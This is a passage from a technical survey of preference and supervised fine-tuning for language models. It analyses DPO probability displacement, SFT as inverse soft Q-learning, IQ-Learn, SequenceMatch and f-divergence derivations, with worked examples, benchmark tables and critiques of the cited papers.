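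Later papers refine the account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that, in models that handle images and text, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an easy negative, one to which the model already assigns low probability. It attributes this to an unregulated gradient on that response rather than to preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss has high curvature, and reports that an optimiser penalising this curvature reduces the effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own samples, and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

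Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that preferred responses can lose probability in a much simpler setting, with one prompt and one-token answers. They trained each model to prefer one answer to another when asked whether it agreed with a statement. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, with most of the lost probability going to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Similar drops occurred in models without prior SFT, so SFT on the preferred answers can't be the whole explanation.

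They explain this geometrically. A model computes each logit as the inner product of a vector for the token and a hidden vector for the text so far. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's. Suppose the preferred token "No" has the vector (−1, 1), the rejected token "Never" has (−2, 0), and "Yes" has (2, 1). Adding the difference between the first two, (1, 1), to the hidden vector leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 3.

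| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 2 | 0.629 | 2 | 0.181 | −1.25 |
| Never (rejected) | 1 | 0.231 | −1 | 0.009 | −3.25 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.140 | 3.5 | 0.810 | 1.75 |

Squeezing alone would have shifted probability toward "No", the most likely token at the start. Here the token that gained the most began as the least likely of the three, so the two mechanisms can shift probability toward different tokens.

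For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors along both responses. They trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability the preferred responses lost. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely, which again shows that the decline isn't inevitable.

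The same effect undermined safety training. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another, and probability shifted to compliant responses. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity prevented the drop, and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

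Because of these failures, reading a trained model's logits as soft Q-values for its judges can be misleading. In the "No" and "Never" example with $\beta=1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, and the log-ratios of the two tokens differ by 2 in the right direction. But "Yes" has a higher log-ratio than either, although no judge compared it with anything.

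## Supervised fine-tuning as inverse soft Q-learning

SFT learns only from demonstrations, whereas DPO learns from judgements about which response is better. The SFT loss follows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrators' choices, although the loss itself contains no reward. In this derivation, the logits are soft Q-values from the start.

### From a reward to the SFT loss

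Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrators are soft-optimal for some unknown reward. Under a good candidate for this reward, the demonstrations should do nearly as well as any policy could. The best attainable sum of reward and entropy is $V(s_0)$, the soft value of the prompt, so the method chooses the reward that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0)\right].$$

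The $V(s_0)$ term keeps the best reward from being infinitely large, because raising the reward helps only if doing so favors the demonstrations over other responses.

Now set $\beta=1$ and replace each reward by $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$, as the soft Bellman equation allows. Regrouping the values as in the DPO derivation then cancels $V(s_0)$:

$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] - V(s_T) = \sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

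The last step uses $V(s_T)=0$. The result is the log-likelihood of the demonstration, so maximising its average over demonstrations is SFT. The objective here subtracts $V(s_0)$, which cancelled in DPO because the two responses shared a prompt.

To check this on the tree with four responses, suppose that demonstrators write AA 60 per cent of the time, AB 10 per cent, BA 20 per cent and BB 10 per cent. Under the grader's rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1, their responses earn 1.5 on average. The root value is 2.627, so the grader's reward scores 1.5 − 2.627 = −1.127. The soft-optimal policy gives the four responses log-probabilities of −0.627, −2.627, −1.627 and −1.627, and their average over the demonstrations is also −1.127. A reward of zero everywhere scores $-\log 4$, or −1.386, so the grader's reward fits the demonstrations better.

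The derivation has five premises, and dropping them has very different consequences.

| Premise | Objective without it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each token leads to exactly one next text | $\sum_t\log\pi$ plus luck terms | Matches SFT only on average over many demonstrations |
| No discounting | $\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi$ | Later tokens count for less |
| Finished responses have value zero | $\sum_t\log\pi - V(s_T)$ | No maximum exists |
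| $\beta=1$ | $\beta\sum_t\log\pi$ | Same best policy, with rewards multiplied by $\beta$ |
| No penalty on the reward | $\sum_t\log\pi$ minus the penalty | Generally a different best policy |

The luck terms from the search-engine example average zero if the demonstrations come from the same environment. Discounting doesn't change the optimum for a model that can fit every next-token distribution exactly. The terminal value matters more, because if the logits after the end of a response are free to change, lowering all of them raises the objective without limit but changes no probability that the model uses. The same problem arises for demonstrations cut off by a length limit, unless the trainer sets the value of the last state to zero.

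### One function in place of a reward and a policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, solved a more general version of this problem, mainly for simulated robots and video games. They start from the saddle-point problem

$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \psi(r) - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] + H(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

The occupancy measures $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the demonstrators and the policy visit each state and take each action there, with later steps discounted. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy, and $\psi$ is a convex penalty on the reward. The inner minimisation finds the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, while the outer maximisation adjusts the reward to increase the demonstrators' expected reward relative to that policy's. Solving this directly requires running reinforcement learning again for every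 candidate reward. Adversarial methods alternate between updating the reward and the policy, which is faster but often makes training unstable.

Garg and colleagues remove the inner problem by changing variables from rewards to Q-functions. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, $r = Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$, so the search can run over Q-functions. For a fixed Q-function, the minimising policy is the softmax of $Q$. Substituting it leaves a problem with a single unknown:

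$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

The function $\phi(x)$ equals $x$ minus the penalty on a reward of $x$, and different penalties correspond to different measures of distance between $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$. The objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is global if $Q$ is a table whose entries can vary independently. This is not guaranteed when $Q$ is a neural network. Training needs only one network. A softmax over its outputs gives the policy, and subtracting the next state's value from an output gives the reward.

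In the robot experiments, Garg and colleagues could compare their results with a known reward. From one demonstration, and with access to the simulator, a humanoid robot reached a return of 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three competing methods. For a one-legged hopper, the recovered rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true ones. Garg and colleagues caution that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's transition rule, so they are not straightforward to use in a different environment.

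### SFT as the case without a penalty

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the IQ-Learn objective to text. Its Proposition 1 states that maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising the SFT loss when there is no discounting and $\phi(x)=x$, which the paper calls a linear conjugate.

The discount needs care here. Garg and colleagues scale their occupancy measures to sum to 1, which puts the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of $V(s_0)$. Keeping the sum over demonstration tokens and simply setting $\gamma=1$ in that factor would delete the term and leave $\sum_t\log\pi + V(s_0)$. Raising every logit at the prompt would then raise the objective without limit. Li, Vu and colleagues instead count visits over a finite response and don't rescale them. The value of the prompt survives, and the objective becomes

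$$J^*(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[\sum_t\log\pi_Q(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$. They only sketch how the policy's own reward and entropy reduce to $V(s_0)$, but a lemma in the *IQ-Learn* paper supplies the step. Under the softmax policy, the average reward plus entropy at each step is $V(s_t)$ minus the average $V(s_{t+1})$, and these differences add up to $V(s_0)$.

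They conclude from the proposition that SFT learns an "implicit, dense, token-level reward model" as well as a policy. The proposition is correct, but $J^*$ depends on $Q$ only through $\pi_Q$, so it does not determine the state-dependent offsets or, as a result, how a response's reward is divided among its tokens.

Their second theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy divided by a constant $\mu$, which measures how strongly the penalty $\psi$ curves. They take this as a sign that rewards recovered from SFT are at least as stable as the policy. But $\mu$ must be positive, and Proposition 1 has no penalty, so the bound doesn't cover SFT. The proof also assumes that the policy matches the demonstrators exactly at the solution. Under a curved penalty, an exact match forces the reward to be the one with the smallest penalty, regardless of what the demonstrators did. For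 a squared penalty, that reward is zero for every token. Experiments are therefore needed to test their further claim that rewards read from SFT models are useful for more reinforcement learning.

### The inferred reward is a log-frequency

A model with unlimited capacity minimises the SFT loss by copying the demonstrators' distribution. The reward it implies for a response is the log of how often demonstrators wrote that response, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For the demonstrators in the tree, setting the reward for AB to zero gives these rewards.

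| Response | Share of demonstrations | Log share | Inferred reward | Grader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 60% | −0.511 | 1.792 | 2 |
| AB | 10% | −2.303 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 20% | −1.609 | 0.693 | 1 |
| BB | 10% | −2.303 | 0 | 1 |

This reward scores −1.089, the highest possible score and slightly above the grader's −1.127. It ranks BA above BB, though the grader scores them equally, and ranks BB equal to AB, though the grader scores AB lower. The calculation uses only the counts of each response. Under Bradley–Terry, a judge who followed the inferred reward would prefer AA to BA 75 per cent of the time, because AA makes up 75 per cent of the demonstrations that are either AA or BA.

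If demonstrators choose responses in proportion to $\exp(R)$, counting how often each response appears recovers $R$ up to a constant. But people also choose responses for other reasons. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, the mistake gets the highest inferred reward. If two answers are equally common, but people phrase the first in ten equally common ways and the second in only one, each phrasing of the first gets $\log 10$, or about 2.30, less reward than the second.

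Most datasets also have just one demonstration per prompt. The likelihood then keeps rising as the model shifts its probability toward that response, so no finite reward maximizes it. In practice, a model's predictions for one prompt depend on what it learned from other prompts, so its probabilities are more like an estimate of what demonstrators would have written. That estimate can be very useful, but Proposition 1 doesn't imply that it measures the quality of a response.

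### Penalising the implied reward

Methods that keep a penalty on the reward do train differently from SFT. With a squared penalty and only demonstration data, Garg and colleagues' objective reduces to likelihood plus the average squared reward. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rederive it for language models with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

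$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\lambda\big(V(s_t) + \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2 - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is SFT. The squared term is called a temporal-difference regulariser, after the algorithms that learn values by comparing successive states. Since $V+\log\pi$ equals $Q$, the expression inside the square is the reward that the logits imply for the demonstrated token. The regulariser pulls this reward toward zero.

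In the tree, with $\lambda=0.5$ and no discounting, the best policy gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 0.454, 0.172, 0.223 and 0.151. These are more even than the demonstrators' shares because the penalty pulls token rewards toward zero, and zero rewards everywhere would make all four responses equally likely. The penalty also determines the logit offsets, because a shift like the earlier addition of 5 to both logits after A creates large token rewards, which greatly increase the squared penalty.

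This calculation relies on several demonstrations for the same prompt. With only one, a model of unlimited capacity can give that demonstration a probability of 1 and every state along it a value of zero. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so the optimum is the same as for SFT. Any benefit on such data must come from how the penalty affects training and generalisation between prompts.

Wulfmeier and colleagues briefly warm up a model with ordinary SFT, then continue to train its existing logits as Q-values. They note that the logits' initial offsets may be far from the right values, but found that training corrected them without special treatment. They tested T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) and news summaries (XSUM). They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on mathematics, Reddit summaries and English–German translation.

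The paper reports that the method improved T5's task performance by a small but notable amount and had a larger effect on the variety of its responses. A plain entropy bonus was a poor substitute, and at a weight of 0.1 it ruined the larger T5 models' summaries. On the smallest subsets of the news data, SFT's performance fell as training went on, while the regularised model's didn't. With PaLM 2, the method did best at low sampling temperatures, though SFT was as good or better over part of the range.

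On the translation task, SFT scored 32.34 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) on the test set. The score rose to 34.84 at $\lambda=0.05$ and stayed between 33.69 and 35.68 up to $\lambda=1$, so most of the gain came with the smallest penalty tested. SFT was overfitting on this task, and the penalty may have helped mainly by preventing that. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model had learned to look ahead.

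The method doesn't require the model to generate text, so the compute it needs is close to that of SFT. The table gives the time for one update in milliseconds, and the time to generate a batch of responses, a step that only an online version would need.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Regularised update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| Generating responses | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

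The online version also applies the penalty to the model's own responses. On GSM8k with T5-base, it made responses considerably more varied but only slightly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the small accuracy gain with a toy maze in which 10 per cent of moves go wrong. When the agent could return to the path after a wrong move, online training raised its success rate by over 11 per cent compared with offline training. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error. A language model that only appends tokens resembles the agent that couldn't return, because it can't remove a wrong token.

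They also checked whether the implied rewards track response quality. For each model-generated response, they summed $Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ and compared the total with a standard score for the task.

| Task and score | Online version | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k, accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

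The numbers are rank correlations, and those for SFT are close to zero. Proposition 1 makes SFT a form of reward learning, but the rewards it learned here barely correlated with response quality. This may be partly because, without discounting, the total reward equals the log-probability of the response plus $V(s_0)$, and SFT leaves $V(s_0)$ arbitrary for every prompt. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would remove this source of noise and be a fairer test. The online version also had the advantage of seeing the model's own poor responses next to the demonstrations.

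### Letting the model take back a token

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had earlier changed the environment by giving the language model a backspace, in order to address compounding error. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the demonstrated text at each token, it has a 37 per cent chance of producing 100 tokens without doing so. SFT penalises such errors, but the demonstrations don't show what to do after one.

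SequenceMatch trains the logits as Q-values with a version of the IQ-Learn objective. Its penalty corresponds to the χ² divergence, an average of squared relative differences, between the model's occupancy measure and an equal mixture of the model's and the data's occupancy measures. The loss therefore includes text the model generates. To save time, the algorithm stores these samples and reuses them for later updates. The backspace action deletes the last token. Demonstrations never use it, so SequenceMatch occasionally inserts a random token into them, followed by a backspace.

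A backspace lets the model return to an earlier text. This violates a premise of Rafailov and colleagues' one-to-one match between rewards and Q-functions, but a discount factor below 1 restores the match. Cundy and Ermon prove that, without backspaces, their loss becomes the discounted likelihood in the earlier table of premises as the penalty approaches zero.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on web text by updating a small set of added weights and the output layer. They compared the results using MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text.

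| Training | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 ± 0.02 |
| SFT with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 ± 0.02 |
| SFT with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 ± 0.03 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss per token, so SFT should score best on it. Adding the backspace alone did not improve MAUVE, which suggests that the loss matters. The lead over the simpler repetition penalty is within the error bars.

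They also trained models on 5,000 arithmetic problems in various number bases and tested them on 200 more. SequenceMatch was more accurate than SFT, but only slightly when the training data had no inserted errors to teach the model to use the backspace. Given four partial answers that began with wrong digits, the model deleted those digits every time but didn't always reach the right answer afterward.

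### Training a separate reward model on demonstrations

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward from demonstrations with a separate network instead of deriving it from the logits. Each reward $r(x,y)$ has an optimal policy under the RLHF objective, and the method adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as likely as possible under that policy. The paper shows that this is equivalent to a saddle-point problem like the one in IQ-Learn, with the KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. If the reward can be any function, the resulting policy is again the demonstrators' distribution.

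They illustrate the benefit with three possible responses, a uniform reference model and a single demonstration. SFT gives the demonstrated response a probability of 1, while their method gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 0.79 for $R=2$ and $\beta=1$. Here $R$ is an upper limit that they place on the reward. The other two responses keep some probability only because of this limit, and the result approaches that of SFT as the limit rises.

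Their first algorithm, Reward-learning Fine-Tune, raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own responses, then uses the learned reward to train the policy by reinforcement learning. In principle the two steps alternate, but one round was enough in the experiments. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, both from the Pythia family, and trained on 10,000 responses from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, which had also selected those 10,000 responses, scored the resulting model higher than one trained by SFT on the same responses.

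The second algorithm has no separate reward model and uses log-ratios, as DPO does. Li, Li and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y$ is a demonstration and $\tilde y$ a response from the current model. They find it remarkable that a problem with only demonstrations leads to a contrast between two responses. However, the second term averages zero, because a model's probabilities always sum to 1, and what remains is the ordinary SFT gradient. The working algorithm differs from SFT because it puts the contrast through DPO's logistic function and generates the responses only at the start of each round. With a single round, it is the same as SPIN, a method that other researchers had proposed as a game between a model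 and its earlier self.

Ten rounds of the new method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT from 59.48 to 61.03 on six standard benchmarks. SPIN reached 61.02 after the same amount of training, so the more frequent rounds made no visible difference. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the new method raised the average from 37.27 after SFT to at most 37.69. The first algorithm takes about twice as long as SFT, plus generation time. The second needs no more memory than SFT but has to generate a response for every training prompt.

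## A single derivation for supervised fine-tuning and DPO

SPIN and the second algorithm of Li, Li and colleagues train on demonstrations with a loss shaped like DPO's. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the ordinary SFT loss from an objective whose solution contains the same implicit reward as DPO. The derivation resembles the one from inverse reinforcement learning, but it replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the base model and allows many measures of distance between the model and the demonstrators. It also leads Wang, Cheng and colleagues to recommend a much smaller learning rate than usual for SFT when DPO will follow.

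### f-divergences and convex conjugates

An f-divergence measures how much a distribution $P$ differs from a distribution $Q$ by applying a function $f$ to the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

The function $f$ must be convex, with $f(1)=0$ so that identical distributions have zero divergence. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the KL divergence, $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$ gives total variation, and $f(u)=(u-1)^2$ gives the Pearson χ² divergence.

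Suppose demonstrators complete "The color of the sky is" with "blue" 80 per cent of the time and "grey" 20 per cent, while a model picks each word half the time. The ratios of the model's probabilities to the demonstrators' are 0.625 for "blue" and 2.5 for "grey". Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.1875 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.30. The Pearson divergence is 0.8 × 0.141 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.5625.

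The convex conjugate of $f$ is another function,

$$f^*(t) = \sup_u\,\{ut - f(u)\},$$

the largest amount by which a straight line of slope $t$ through the origin rises above $f$. For Pearson at $t=1$, the gap $u-(u-1)^2$ is largest at $u=1.5$, where it equals 1.25. The general formula is $t^2/4+t$, for $t\ge -2$. Taking the conjugate twice gives back $f$, so a divergence can also be written as a maximum over scores $g(x)$:

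$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \max_g\,\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(g)]\big\}.$$

In the example, the best Pearson scores are −0.75 for "blue" and 3 for "grey". The first average is 1.125 and the second is 0.5625, so their difference is again 0.5625. A high score marks a token that the model overuses, so $-g$ behaves like a reward, with a value of 0.75 for "blue" and −3 for "grey". Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) used this rewriting to train image generators in *f-GAN*, and Wang and colleagues rely on that paper's tables of conjugates.

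### From matching distributions to the SFT loss

The starting point is an imitation objective with a penalty,

$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the state–action distributions of the model and the demonstrators, meaning how often each reaches a given text and then picks a given token. Wang and colleagues prefer the KL penalty to an entropy bonus because entropy treats the whole vocabulary alike and could damage what the base model learned about language in pre-training.

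The first step rewrites the divergence with the conjugate, renames $-g$ as a reward $r$, and swaps the order of minimum and maximum:

$$-\min_r\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[f^*(-r)] + \max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\}\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the RLHF problem for the reward $r$, whose solution is known in closed form. Its value is $V(s_0)$, and over a whole response the reward and the best policy satisfy

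$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + V(s_0) - V(s_T).$$

Now the choice of divergence matters. Wang and colleagues choose total variation and give its conjugate as $f^*(t)=t$. The objective becomes the average reward of the demonstrations minus $V(s_0)$. Putting in the expression for the reward cancels $V(s_0)$ and leaves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\beta\log\pi(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) - V(s_T)\big].$$

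The reference term doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the derivation assumes that the value after the end of the response is constant too. This leaves only the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and maximising it is SFT. DPO puts the same expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model, where $V(s_0)$ cancels between the two responses.

They summarise this by saying that SFT and DPO search the same "optimal policy-reward subspace", the set of rewards paired with their optimal policies. SFT moves toward the demonstrations, and DPO moves away from rejected responses and toward preferred ones. But every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward, so this set contains every language model and no training method can leave it. SFT and DPO use the same formula to turn probabilities into rewards, but they can still learn conflicting rewards because SFT fits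 how often demonstrators wrote each response, while DPO fits which responses judges preferred.

### Total variation leads somewhere else

The step that produces SFT requires $f^*(t)=t$ for every $t$, but total variation satisfies this only for $-\tfrac12\le t\le\tfrac12$. Its conjugate $f^*(t)$ is the supremum of $ut-\tfrac12|u-1|$ over $u\ge0$, since $u$ is a ratio of probabilities. For $t$ in this range, the supremum is reached at $u=1$ and equals $t$. Above $\tfrac12$, the expression grows without limit as $u$ increases, so the conjugate is infinite. Below $-\tfrac12$, the maximum is at $u=0$, and the conjugate stays at $-\tfrac12$. The supplement to Nowozin and colleagues lists the conjugate as $t$ with this range, but the corresponding table in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* omits the range.

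Under total variation, rewards can't go below $-\tfrac12$ and get no extra credit for going above $\tfrac12$, whereas SFT has no such limits. Suppose the answer is a single token, the base model picks "blue" and "grey" equally often, and demonstrators always write "blue". With $\beta=1$, the rewards under total variation are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the best policy picks "blue" with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.731. SFT would push that probability to 1. If the demonstrators split 80 to 20, total variation still gives 0.731 at $\beta=1$, but it reproduces the 80 per cent exactly once $\beta$ falls below about 0.72.

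The divergence that really has the identity as its conjugate can be found by conjugating back:

$$f(u) = \sup_t\,\{ut - t\} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u=1,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This divergence is zero if the model matches the demonstrators exactly and infinite otherwise. SFT is therefore still a special case of the general objective, but the special case is exact matching. *Beyond Imitation* used the same linear conjugate to get SFT from IQ-Learn, but with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty used here.

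### The theorem about logits

Wang and colleagues also extend to SFT the claim that *From r to Q* made about DPO. In the notation used here, their theorem states that during SFT the logits satisfy

$$z(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C(s),$$

where $Q$ belongs to the model's implicit reward and $C(s)$ depends only on the state. They then equate this sum with the token's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. By the Bellman equation, that is $Q(s,a)$ alone, so the second equality can hold only if $C(s)=0$, and nothing in SFT makes it zero.

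The proof sets the model, a softmax of its logits, equal to the optimal policy, a softmax of Q-values. The logits then equal $\frac{\tau}{\beta}Q(s,a)+C(s)$, the relation already derived for arbitrary logits. No step uses demonstrations or a training loss, so the result holds equally for a base model before SFT and for a network with random weights. It therefore can't show that SFT has taught a model to estimate returns.

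Another difficulty is which reward the theorem is about. The implicit reward in the derivation above keeps $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ outside the Q-function, so its Q-values match the *change* in the logits from the reference model, not the logits themselves. $C(s)$ can't absorb the difference, because $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ varies from token to token.

The paper acknowledges that $C(s)$ is a problem for comparing states. It assumes that $C(s)$ usually varies less between two states than the value does, and supports this indirectly by comparing how different models rank the same states by log-sum-exp. This assumption is about trained networks and is not part of the theorem, so only measurement can show whether it holds.

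### The missing KL term

The original objective includes a KL penalty, but the only part of it left in the final SFT loss is the term $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. This term is constant for each demonstration, so its gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues regard this as a defect of SFT. In most reinforcement learning for language models, the penalty limits how far the policy moves, and they argue that without it the model starts DPO too far from the base model.

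They are right that nothing in SFT pulls the model back toward the base model. The corrected choice of divergence explains this more simply. If the policy must match the demonstrators exactly, only one policy is allowed, so the KL penalty can't affect which one is chosen. Setting the conjugate to the identity therefore removes the KL term's influence before any gradient is taken.

Their first remedy is to lower the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient in each update. They offer it as a heuristic. It doesn't follow from the mathematics, because the learning rate changes how fast training moves but not where the loss has its minimum. Suppose a model's only parameter is the difference between the logits of "blue" and "grey", which starts at zero, and every demonstration says "blue". Many small updates whose learning rates add up to 10 bring the probability of "blue" to about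 0.90. The same number of updates at a quarter of the rate brings it only to 0.72. Four times as many updates at the lower rate bring it to 0.90, and at either rate it approaches 1 if training continues.

Adding an explicit penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with weight 1 to the SFT loss in this example moves the minimum to a probability of 0.78, and longer training doesn't go past it. A low learning rate resembles such a penalty only if the number of updates is also limited. Even then, it shrinks every update, including ones that barely affect the model's output distribution, whereas the KL penalty resists changes to that distribution.

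### Losses from two other divergences

The second remedy is to choose a divergence whose conjugate is not a straight line. Write $R$ for the implied reward of a demonstration, $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V(s_0)-V(s_T)$. The two losses that Wang and colleagues test maximise these quantities:

| Divergence | Conjugate $f^*(t)$ | Quantity maximised | Weight on each demonstration's gradient |
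|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ² | $t^2/4+t$ | $R - R^2/4$ | $1-R/2$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $t/(1-t)$ | $1-\frac{1}{1+R}$ | $1/(1+R)^2$ |

The last column, obtained by differentiation, shows how they restrain training. At $R=0$ both weights are 1, as in SFT. Under Pearson, the weight falls to zero at $R=2$ and is negative beyond it, so training lowers the reward of any demonstration above that point. Under squared Hellinger, the weight falls to 1/4 at $R=1$ and 1/100 at $R=9$.

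As printed, these two losses omit the $V(s_0)$ term that the general objective subtracts. The omission doesn't affect the probabilities in SFT, where $V(s_0)$ cancels, but it matters here. Adding a positive constant to every logit at the prompt raises $V(s_0)$ without changing any probability, so a model could reach the Pearson optimum of $R=2$ without learning anything from the demonstration. With the missing term restored, the Pearson objective is the log-ratio minus $R^2/4$. A model of unlimited capacity with one demonstration per prompt then ends up giving that demonstration a probability of 1, as it did under the squared penalty of Wulfmeier and colleagues.

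The squared Hellinger formula is valid only for $R>-1$, because Nowozin and colleagues restrict its conjugate to $t<1$. At $R=-1.5$ it evaluates to 3, higher than any value in the permitted range, so training needs a safeguard against demonstrations that become less likely. A divergence between state–action distributions also requires applying $f^*$ to the reward of each token, but the printed losses apply it to the whole response. The two give the same result when $f^*$ is linear but can differ greatly for Pearson, where a rise of only 0.01 in the log-probability of each of 300 tokens adds 3 to $R$, enough to pass the peak if the values stay the same.

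The losses may still work. They are reasonable ways to slow training on demonstrations the model has already absorbed, and the experiments can be judged on their own. But if the losses do work, that would be weak evidence for the derivation.

### Experiments on Llama and Mistral

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraChat-200K, a set of demonstration dialogues, and then on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs. For the first stage, they lowered the learning rate from the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral. They kept the DPO settings the same, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and $\beta=0.01$.

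The main benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each response with one from a fixed competitor. The table gives the win rate in per cent, corrected for the judge's preference for long responses.

| First stage | Llama before DPO | Llama after DPO | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| SFT, smaller learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
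| Pearson loss | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger loss | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

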